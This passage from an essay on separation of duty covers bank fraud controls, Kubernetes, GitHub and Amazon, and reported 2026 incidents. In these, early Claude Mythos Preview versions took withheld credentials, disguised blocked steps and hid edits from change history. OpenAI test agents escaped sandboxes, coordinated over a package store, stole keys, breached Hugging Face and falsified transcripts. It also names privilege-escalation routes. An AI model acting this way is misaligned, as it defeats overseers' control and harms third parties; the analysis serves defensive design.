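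He also had access that a strict separation of duty would have denied him. France's banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, found that traders on his desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the bank's system. The bank already had a project to stop traders entering their own deals, according to the regulator's decision in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), but it was not due to reach Kerviel's desk until later in 2008. The system also let him record accounting adjustments that only trading assistants were supposed to make. The inspectors did not find that he had used anyone else's identity without that person's knowledge, so most of the fraud used his own permissions.

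The assistant assigned to Kerviel was supposed to provide the first check on his activity, and reported to the operations division, which was independent of the traders. The Commission bancaire concluded that the assistants were not independent enough in practice. This assistant entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades and seven adjustments of more than €50 million each. He also sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question him during the criminal investigation, so they left the matter to the courts. Only Kerviel stood trial, and a court convicted him in 2010.

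The bank's rules made Kerviel's manager responsible for approving his results, but the manager left in January 2007 and the bank did not fill the post until April. In March, Kerviel validated the monthly earnings of his main trading account himself. By the end of that month, he had built a hidden position of €5.5 billion.

Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing, but they denied it. The French news site Mediapart describes a report that doubted their denials because alerts about his trading had become so frequent in 2007. The bank's own inspectors found no evidence that his superiors knew about the false trades, but the bank had an interest in that finding. The inspectors did find that his former manager had tolerated smaller unauthorised bets within a single day. If his superiors did know more, they were not independent checkers, and the separation of duty was weaker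 than the bank admitted.

### Why 74 alerts did not stop him

Société Générale's inspectors identified 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a news article on risk.net, gives an earlier count of 93. The alerts came from 11 kinds of control, and the four that raised the most accounted for 55 alerts.

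| Control | Alerts | Why staff went no further |
|---|---:|---|
| Monitoring of market risk | 25 | They blamed recurring problems with recording trades, told Kerviel and his managers, and checked that the figures returned to normal. |
| Monthly comparison of trading and accounting results | 13 | They did not test Kerviel's explanations. His managers did not react when told. |
| Trades that failed to pass between the front- and back-office systems | 10 | They followed the procedure, which did not tell them to verify his answers or inform a superior. |
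| Review of large changes in account balances | 7 | They only had to confirm that management data explained the balances. |

The inspectors found very few cases in which staff had broken a procedure. Employees asked Kerviel about an anomaly, received an answer and closed the matter once he had corrected or cancelled the trade. He supported some answers with seven forged emails. The Commission bancaire adds that the control units were overloaded and gave priority to clearing anomalies. The units worked product by product and had no system for noticing that many anomalies involved the same trader.

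Nobody reviewed cancelled or modified trades, and the desk's limits applied only to its net position, after purchases and sales had offset each other. A false trade could therefore hide a real one of any size. The bank's internal auditors had already recommended stronger controls over changes and cancellations, but managers underestimated the risk and acted slowly.

In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank to ask about Kerviel's strategy, mentioning purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The compliance department passed his explanations on to the exchange.

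The bank eventually caught Kerviel because it had kept a copy of trade data that he could not withdraw. In early January 2008, risk staff noticed eight very large trades with a single counterparty. The employee who asked Kerviel about them later admitted not understanding his reply. Kerviel cancelled the trades, the alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the problem solved. But the accounting division had received its data the day before the cancellation. A week later, it used that data to calculate how much capital the bank needed, and the eight trades made the figure far too high.

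An accountant who could not follow Kerviel's explanation took it to a manager. At a meeting two days later, Kerviel named a different counterparty, and the next day he produced another forged email to support the new claim. His colleagues then contacted that counterparty and learned that the trade did not exist. As in Dixon, somebody discovered the fraud by getting evidence from a party the fraudster did not control.

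The Commission bancaire reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. It rejected the defence that senior management had not known about the weaknesses.

### How often fraud involves collusion or weak controls

Two famous cases cannot show how often separation of duty fails. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners publishes the largest regular survey of fraud by people against their own employers. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, 49% of cases involved two or more people acting together. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. About half of the accomplices the examiners identified were other employees. Many of the rest were suppliers or customers, whom a company's internal separation of duties does not cover.

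Survey respondents also named the main weakness behind each fraud. They cited a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, the override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Dixon fits the first category, while Société Générale had elements of all three, which shows how much these figures depend on which single cause an investigator chooses.

ACFE gathered the cases through an online survey of its certified examiners between July and September 2025. Each examiner described the largest workplace fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable.

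The survey covers only frauds that somebody discovered, investigated and solved. It leaves out frauds that are still hidden, as Crundwell's was for two decades, and frauds that a control prevented. It also favours large cases, which may involve collusion more often than small ones. The 49% is therefore not the rate at which separation of duty fails. A high share of collusion could mean that the control works, if it stops most people who act alone. The survey doesn't show whether this is so, because separation of duty is not among the 18 controls whose effects it measures.

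### Which conditions carry over to software agents

Separation of duty relies on assumptions about how people behave, and a company that applies it to AI agents needs to know which assumptions still hold. One assumption is that people have separate interests. A warehouse clerk gains nothing when a buyer invents a supplier, and may have to answer for the missing stock. Kerviel's assistant reported to different managers, but his daily work was to help Kerviel, and he repeated Kerviel's explanations to other departments.

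An agent has no salary or career to protect, so its interests can differ from another agent's only through the tasks, instructions and evidence the company gives it. If the company with the invoice agent adds a second agent to check the first, and judges both by how quickly they clear the queue, it repeats the mistake at Société Générale, where the control staff also concentrated on clearing anomalies. It is better to judge the checker by the errors it finds and to let it get delivery records directly from the warehouse. Even then, two copies of one model may not be independent.

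Many controls assume a thief who wants money, but Kerviel broke the rules to get better results. An AI agent told to finish a task by five o'clock could have a similar reason to exceed its authority.

Fear of punishment is harder to reproduce in an AI agent. In the ACFE survey, employers dismissed 68% of perpetrators and referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of the referred cases, 72% ended in a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. Crundwell received a prison sentence of nearly 20 years. A company can withdraw an agent's permissions or replace its model, but it should not rely on the prospect of either to change what the agent does. The threat of punishment can still influence the people around the agent, such as a security officer who approves requests without reading them.

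Recruiting an accomplice is also risky. Suppose a fraud needs the help of three colleagues, and each has a 50% chance of reporting the approach. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is one in eight. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

An agent may face much less risk. If it can start and instruct other agents, it can create an accomplice instead of persuading one. Even if it does not control the approver, it may be able to reword its request until the approver agrees. The multiplication also fails if the approvers tend to make the same mistake, because the second and third approvals may then add little protection beyond the first. But a company can record every message between its agents and block those that have no business purpose, which it could never do with employees who talk over lunch.

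Job rotation and compulsory leave carry over best to AI agents. Both work by having someone else see a person's records. Société Générale had a leave rule for this reason but did not enforce it. A senior manager raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times and accepted his explanations. Organisations in the ACFE survey with job rotation or mandatory holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without. These controls may not have caused the difference, since organisations that use them may also have other good controls.

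A company can stop an agent at any time, without arranging leave, and give its work to another agent or a person. But the replacement must start from the original records. If it relies on the first agent's notes, it is in the same position as the colleague who collected Crundwell's post and set her letters aside. An outside auditor also needs the original records, because one who sees only the logs that a company selects could miss a failure, just as Dixon's auditors accepted invoices that Crundwell had made herself.

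Limits that the computer enforces do not depend on the user's motives. If the bank had removed Kerviel's right to enter and delete trades, he would have needed someone else's help with every fictitious trade, not only the 15% that his assistant entered. The same limit would hold for an agent, as long as it could not get around the system. But the limit would not make the person or program with the other duty more careful. Software could have connected the 74 alerts to one trader more easily than Société Générale's overworked staff, but it could also have followed the same inadequate procedures exactly.

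## Kubernetes, GitHub and Amazon: limits on self-granted permissions and self-approved changes

Software companies already enforce limits of this kind on who can run programs and change code. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, restricts the permissions its users can grant. GitHub restricts who can approve a change its coding agent wrote. Amazon normally required a second person's approval for changes to its live systems, but according to press reports, engineers using its AI tool Kiro did not need that approval in December 2025, when the tool caused an outage.

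### Kubernetes: granting only what you hold

Kubernetes keeps its permission table in two kinds of record. A role lists permitted actions, such as reading a certain type of data. A role binding gives a role to a user, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program. A binding can cover the whole cluster of machines or only a namespace, which is a named section of the cluster.

According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, users can normally create or change a role only if they already hold every permission in it, across at least the same scope as the role. Similarly, they can create or change a binding, which gives a role to users, only if they hold every permission in that role. For example, a user who cannot list Secrets (stored passwords and tokens) across the whole cluster cannot write a cluster-wide role that includes this permission or give anyone an existing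 role that includes it. Kubernetes checks this in the API that receives all requests, so the limits apply even if a company uses a different system to authorize ordinary requests.

The rule has two exceptions, and both are permissions in their own right. "Escalate" lets a user put any permission into a role. "Bind" lets a user hand out a particular role without holding what is in it. Kubernetes gives the example of user-1, who can create bindings in one namespace, user-1-namespace, and has "bind" for three standard roles called admin, edit and view. If user-1 has no other permissions, the rules lead to these results:

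| What user-1 tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give a colleague the view role in user-1-namespace | Allowed | "Bind" covers the view role. |
| Give a colleague the view role in another namespace | Refused | User-1 can create bindings only in user-1-namespace. |
| Give a colleague the cluster-admin role, which permits everything | Refused | "Bind" does not cover it, and user-1 does not hold its permissions. |
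| Write a new role | Refused | User-1 can create bindings but not roles. |
| Take the admin role personally | Allowed | The conditions concern the issuer and the role, not the recipient. |

The list of three roles is optional. If an administrator leaves it out, user-1 can grant any cluster role within the namespace, including cluster-admin.

The last row of the table matters most for agents. An agent with "bind" for a role, and the right to create bindings, can give itself that role, so an administrator should treat it as if it already had the role. Clark and Wilson's rule E4 would forbid this, because it bars anyone who can certify an entry from using it. The normal Kubernetes rule is almost the reverse, since it requires issuers to hold the permissions they grant. With "bind", a company can create something like Clark and Wilson's security officer, who grants access without having it, but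 the company needs a further check to stop officers from granting themselves access.

### Why a group cannot add to its combined permissions

The Kubernetes rule has a useful consequence that takes only a few lines to prove. Take any group of parties and let U₀ be the set of permissions that at least one of them holds at the start. Let Uₜ be the same set after t changes. Assume that only members of the group make grants to other members, that nobody uses an exception, and that any party a member creates starts with no permissions and joins the group. Each change is then of one of three types:

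- A member gives a set of permissions S to another member. The rule requires the issuer to hold everything in S, so S is already part of Uₜ. The new combined set is Uₜ ∪ S, which equals Uₜ.
- Someone removes a permission. The combined set stays the same or shrinks.
- A member creates a new party. The party has no permissions yet, so the combined set stays the same.

No change can add a permission to the set, so by induction Uₜ is contained in U₀ however many changes the group makes. This holds even when a member edits a shared role, which gives the new permissions to everyone who has the role, because the editor must already hold them all. The exceptions, "escalate" and "bind", are also permissions, so a group that starts without them cannot grant them to itself.

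For the company with the invoice agent, the group would be the agent and everything it starts. If the agent could not release a payment at the beginning, none of its helpers ever could, no matter how many it created or how they passed permissions among themselves. Wei and Xiong prove a similar result for their access control model, in which authority can only narrow as one agent delegates to another. The L3M runtime applies the same principle to grants from parent to child agents.

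The proof does not cover whoever set up the system. Someone has to grant the first permissions in a new cluster without having received them from anyone else. Kubernetes handles this with a credential for the group system:masters, which has the cluster-admin role from the start. If an agent obtains that credential, U₀ includes every permission and the proof no longer limits what the agent can do.

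### What one member can gain from another

Permissions can be redistributed unsafely within a group even if the group's combined set stays the same. For example, a group might include a finance manager who can release payments and an invoice agent that can enter invoices. If the manager grants the agent permission to release payments, the combined set does not change and the Kubernetes rule allows the grant, but the agent can now pay an invoice it made up. The check for incompatible permissions in *Apply grant* would block this grant, which a rule based only on the issuer's permissions cannot do.

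An agent may not need a grant to expand its permissions. Kubernetes leaves Secrets out of its standard view role because they can contain the credentials of service accounts. Someone who reads those credentials can act as any service account in the namespace, which Kubernetes calls "a form of privilege escalation". No role or binding changes when this happens, so the proof does not cover it.

The right to start programs can have the same effect. Programs in a cluster run in units called pods, and each pod normally receives a service account's credentials automatically. The Kubernetes documentation warns that if a company gives every service account full access, anyone who can create a pod has full access too. A cautious administrator could count every account whose credentials an agent can reach as part of the agent's group. The bound would then hold for those credentials as well, but the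 group's total permissions might be much larger than the agent's own.

Kubernetes grants almost nothing to ordinary service accounts by default, and recommends a separate account with its own role for each application. According to the documentation, this takes more work than granting broad permissions. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* also lists permissions that can let a holder gain further access. It recommends regular reviews, partly because an attacker who can create an account under a deleted user's name inherits any rights the administrators forgot to remove.

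### The 1976 theorem on leaking rights

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can work out, for every permission system, whether an agent could ever gain a certain permission. A company that writes whatever rules suit it may therefore be unable to have a program check them for this.

The model is a table with a row for each party, a column for each party or piece of data, and a set of rights in each cell. The table changes only through a fixed list of commands. A command first checks that certain rights are present. It can then add or delete rights and create or destroy parties and data. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that did not already contain it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it.

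Leaks are not always bad, since any useful system lets people share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted parties from the table before asking whether the system is safe. Otherwise the answer is "unsafe" just because an administrator could grant the right.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any Turing machine with a permission table:

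1. Each cell of the tape becomes a party, and each party owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the party holds over itself. One party also holds a right that marks the machine's position and current state.
3. Each instruction of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and adds the new ones. If the machine moves past the last cell, the command creates another party.

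The right that stands for the final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always detect leaks could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do. Harrison and colleagues also showed that, even for a single fixed set of commands, there may be no algorithm that can decide for every starting table whether a right can leak.

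This proof depends on the ability to create new parties. If no command can create parties or data, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it can take an impractical amount of time. The harder case arises in ordinary business systems when agents start other agents.

In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 paper, but its main theorem still holds. They also proved that a question companies would ask, whether a particular party can gain a particular right to a particular item, is undecidable in the same model.

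Some systems are still predictable. *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues themselves concluded that designers must work with restricted or individual cases.

Tripunitara and Li give a small example of how a restriction helps. Alice owns a file that nobody has permission to read. The only command that adds the read right requires its user to own the file and already have the read right. So nobody, including Alice, can ever gain it, and we can show this in one sentence without searching through endless sequences of commands.

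The Kubernetes rule works the same way. Its designers chose a property that each grant must preserve, so the system can check a single grant without considering what might happen later. But the rule also blocks some harmless grants, and administrators then use the "bind" and "escalate" exceptions. Each use of an exception brings back some of the uncertainty that the rule removed, so a company should know exactly who holds them.

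### GitHub: who may approve the agent's code

GitHub applies separation of duty to code changes. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and a company can require one or more approvals before anyone merges it into the main version. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can take a task from a person, write the code and open the pull request itself.

If the agent alone counted as the author of a change, the person who set the task could approve it as an independent reviewer. GitHub doesn't allow this where approvals are required. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users that their approval of a Copilot pull request "won't count toward the required number" and that another reviewer must approve it. Another version of the guidance specifies that this applies to the person who asked Copilot for the change.

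The rule was slightly stricter during the agent's public preview, when GitHub did not let the requester approve at all. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes this version and adds that each of the agent's changes names the person who assigned the task as a co-author. Under both versions, a developer who assigns Copilot a task cannot supply the required approval in a project that requires one, and the rule has no effect in a project that requires none. The rule also depends on the other reviewer being able to tell real colleagues from invented ones, and in July 2026 an agent in the AI Security Institute's tests deceived a reviewer with false identities.

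GitHub has a second control for programs that the agent writes. Projects often use automated workflows to test or release code, and these can have access to passwords and tokens. By default, the workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button to approve them. GitHub advises that person to check changes to the workflow files especially carefully. An agent that could rewrite a workflow and start it would in effect be running its own program with the workflow's credentials. In March 2026, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* announced a setting that lets a project's administrators remove the approval step, because waiting for a click slows down testing.

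GitHub has since let an AI reviewer replace the second person. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews by Copilot code review, a separate feature that comments on proposed changes, to pull requests written by bots, including the Copilot cloud agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approvals could count towards the required number. This option is off by default. Administrators can enable it for a whole company or for single projects, and choose which files Copilot may approve. If the author adds new code after an approval, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

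The announcement mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If there is none, a developer in a project with one required approval could ask Copilot for a change, have Copilot approve it, and then merge it without any other person seeing it. The rule against approving one's own request would still apply, but it would no longer guarantee that a second person reviews the change.

The AI reviewer's independence is also doubtful because, according to GitHub, the reviewer takes a project's custom instructions from the version of the code under review. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets whoever writes a change rewrite the reviewer's guidance in the same pull request. Administrators can reduce the risk by keeping the instruction files off the list that Copilot may approve. GitHub's *Application card* warns that the reviewer may miss problems,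 especially in large or complex changes, and recommends careful human review as well. The August update also extended automatic reviews to very large pull requests.

### Amazon: the Kiro outage of December 2025

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, shows what can happen when an agent has a person's permissions and nobody else has to approve its changes. The *Financial Times* reported on the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act on a user's behalf, make some changes. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS had given the tool the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the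 engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the outage on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and not on AI. It argued that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

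An unnamed senior AWS employee said there had been at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable", and other employees linked one to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The accounts do largely agree that the engineer had too much access and that Kiro used it. Amazon's rebuttal did not dispute that a second approval was missing, and the company later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder considers the new safeguards hard to reconcile with the claim of user error. That seems unfair to Amazon, since a second reviewer catches human mistakes too. But whether the person or the AI was to blame matters little for the design of the controls, because in either case one party could destroy a live system alone.

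Kiro did not expand its permissions, so a rule like Kubernetes's would have made no difference. AWS could have limited the damage by registering Kiro as a separate party with fewer permissions, or by requiring a colleague to approve any deletion. The default prompt would not have involved a second person, because the engineer who gave Kiro the task would also have answered the prompt. GitHub's rule is more realistic because it treats that engineer as one of the authors.

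Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, also tightened its approvals a few months later. Fortune (2026) describes an outage that left shoppers unable to check out or see prices, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with the help of generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes. This gives each change a second reader but concentrates the work on a small group. If AI tools produce code faster than senior engineers can read it, they may approve changes without checking them, much as the control staff at Société Générale cleared alerts without investigating them.

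### Do roles suit an agent that writes its own programs?

Wei and Xiong object to using roles for agents at all. They argue that roles worked well for managing employees because the software people ran under a role behaved as its designers expected, but that an agent under a role "writes what the role means". In their example, an agent must draft a report from approved records, and it can either work on the records locally or send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans meet the goal, but a role broad enough for the second allows a disclosure that the first does not need.

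The proof about groups still holds despite the objection, because it allows the parties to make any grants in any order. It therefore covers an agent that invents a new plan every minute. But the objection does cast doubt on the judgement that a given role is harmless. An administrator may give an engineer the right to delete an environment, assuming the engineer will use it rarely and after some thought. The administrator can't assume this of an agent with the same right, as Amazon discovered.

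How serious this is depends on what the permission allows. The right to run *Enter invoice* has much the same effect whoever holds it, because someone has examined the procedure and fixed what it can do. The right to run any command, or to start any program in a Kubernetes cluster, has no fixed effect, because the agent chooses what to run. Clark and Wilson tied each permission to a certified procedure. GitHub's default for workflows follows the same approach, because the agent can write a program but a person decides whether it runs with the project's credentials. Coding agents are only useful if they can run a lot of new code, so a company cannot limit them to examined procedures everywhere. It can let them run new programs freely in a sandbox that contains no valuable credentials, and require examined procedures on live systems.

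Even a narrow procedure can permit too much. Wei and Xiong point out that permission to send mail does not specify which mail, so a certifier would have to restrict the recipients and the content as well. They also note that two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them, even if the company wanted only one. A list of permissions cannot prevent this by itself because it records what the agents may do but not how often, so the second purchase does not expand the group's combined permissions. To enforce a limit on the whole task, the system needs a shared count that it updates with every purchase.

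## Agents that took access outside the permission system: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's test agents

Limits on what agents may grant, approve or buy work only if the agents cannot get around the software that enforces them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had gotten around such software. Most of Anthropic's cases happened while its staff were using early versions of a new model. OpenAI's agents were doing training exercises and tests, and they eventually broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

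### Claude Mythos Preview in internal use

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report from April, describes what early versions did next. Most of the incidents that involved new authority correspond to a condition that the Clark–Wilson rules depend on.

| What an early version did | What failed |
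|---|---|
| Obtained credentials for messaging services, source code and Anthropic's API, which the company had deliberately withheld | Identity: a service treats whoever holds a credential as its owner. |
| Used a tool meant only for editing files to run commands | Certification: the tool could do more than its intended job. |
| Edited files that it had no permission to edit | Enforcement: a flaw let the edits through. |
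| Kept edits of this kind out of the change history | Logging: the record was incomplete. |
| Tried to start a program with elevated permissions, despite a block | Nothing: the system blocked the next attempt too. |

The blocked attempt comes closest to an agent expanding its own permissions. It happened under an early version of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. The agent acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to disguise the same step, and auto mode blocked that too. An agent may therefore agree with a rule and still try to break it. In other cases, agents tried to get around an obstacle after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to.

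Anthropic had chosen not to give the model the withheld credentials, but they were still present on computers where it worked.

In some of the incidents, the model did not need new authority. A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a separate test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox and send the researcher a message. It did both as asked, but it also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had requested.

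Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Attempts to hide a violation occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. That rate covers only the attempts Anthropic recognised, and the company warns that it could be higher in other kinds of work.

Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by reckless means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. Its researchers also found patterns associated with concealment in the model's internal activity during the cover-ups, and concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive. Both findings can be true, because an agent can deceive people while trying to succeed at its job, as Kerviel did when he hid his trades to look successful.

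Anthropic adjusted the training several times and considers the final version greatly improved. It found no clear cover-ups by that version, but the model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. Anthropic advised outside users not to deploy the model where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. Because the model was more reliable, staff gave it more access and watched it less closely, and it could do more harm when it did misbehave. Anthropic did not know how serious the risk was when it first gave the model to staff. The incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests could not easily reproduce. A company that gives an agent wide permissions because it behaved well in tests could also underestimate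 the risk.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can attack software through a given flaw. It ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download packages the agents couldn't download directly.

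In July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the escape to a previously unknown flaw in this service. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report traced the events to the spring, when agents began using Artifactory to leave each other messages. The timeline below combines these accounts with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026).

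| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. |
| 26 June | Agents use another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents brings Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilds it, reports the administrator flaw to JFrog and resumes testing. |
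| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face. |
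| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. |
| 27 July | JFrog announces that it has released a fix to all its customers. |

Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part.

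OpenAI blames the attack largely on agents that were looking for ways to cheat on tasks they could not solve. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research also investigated the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed that the scorer would reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

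OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the evaluation and advised that it could continue. On 5 July, others found an unauthorised administrator account. They repaired the service, and testing resumed two days later, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were. Société Générale's staff had made a similar mistake when they corrected each of Kerviel's anomalies without asking what connected them. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the expanded monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

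According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies' precautions that could open in December 2026 or January 2027. They would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's separate disclosure that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its questions. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the AI Act. However, the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

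### A package store that became a message board

OpenAI intended most of its test agents to work in isolation. It gave them a shared credential for Artifactory so that they could install packages, but the credential also let them write to the service. OpenAI says the agents used it to build their first message board "without exploiting a vulnerability". JFrog also describes agents using an upload credential to create a shared memory.

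OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July, but agents soon found another way to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues report that this required only the permissions needed to install packages, and that Artifactory was not designed to prevent its users from communicating. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

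In Clark and Wilson's terms, the procedure did more than anyone had certified it to do. A certifier who checked only whether Artifactory installed packages correctly would have approved it. The certifier also needed to check what else an agent could change by using it, and who could see the change. Those checks would take much longer for a large commercial product than for a small program such as *Apply grant*.

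Even careful certification under the nine rules might have missed the message board. The rules protect constrained data from improper changes, but an agent can leave a note in a package store without corrupting any package. The rules also don't forbid communication between parties, who could use it to conspire and defeat separation of duty. A company can monitor the messages between its agents only if it knows every channel they could use, including services that nobody thinks of as a channel.

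The messages also affected what agents were willing to do. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could manipulate each other, since they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The second agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first, but no system checked who had given the approval. A rule that requires approval is useful only with that check.

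### Flaws in the software that enforces the rules

The events of 26 June were a more familiar kind of security failure. Agents held an ordinary credential for Artifactory, and a flaw caused the service to issue them an administrator's credential. The fifth condition for keeping a permission table valid is that nobody can alter the enforcing software. No one had altered Artifactory at this point, so the condition is too weak. The software must also be free of flaws that let a party skip its checks or make them give the wrong result.

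The agents then altered the service. They used their administrator rights to create more administrator accounts and install add-ons that ran their commands. In the model company, this would be like an agent taking control of the grant service. The agent could write any row to the table without passing the four checks in *Apply grant*. The company could no longer trust any later version of the table without comparing it with records from elsewhere.

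On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrators' credentials. Anyone with this key can make credentials that the service will accept as genuine, so authentication under rule E3 no longer proves a user's identity. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators themselves. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up the service on 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

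The use of the Hugging Face credentials was an identity failure that the Clark–Wilson rules cannot detect, because the credentials belonged to real users who had permission to write and had exposed them by accident. The case also shows a limit of the Kubernetes proof that a group cannot add to its combined permissions. Agents that can search the internet can reach credentials that strangers have left in public, and no administrator can list those in advance.

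### Records that the agents falsified

The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts of their work, so some tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had succeeded in falsifying small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. If both findings are right, the agents could falsify the transcripts but not OpenAI's logs.

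Rule C4 bars procedures from rewriting the log to prevent falsified records, but a party that can choose what enters the log has nearly the same power as one that can rewrite it. The early version of Mythos Preview that kept its edits out of the change history had this power. Anyone who relied on the history would have concluded that nobody had changed the files. Extra logs that the procedures do not write, like those IBM kept, would help with agents too.

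A log must also identify who acted. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not show which agent had written a message. Hugging Face had better evidence and reconstructed the attack in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events, with the help of its own AI agents.

Even an excellent log would not have kept the agents out. The outside researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A company that relies on people to read such records will learn late, if at all, that an agent has gained authority.

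### Are these ordinary security bugs?

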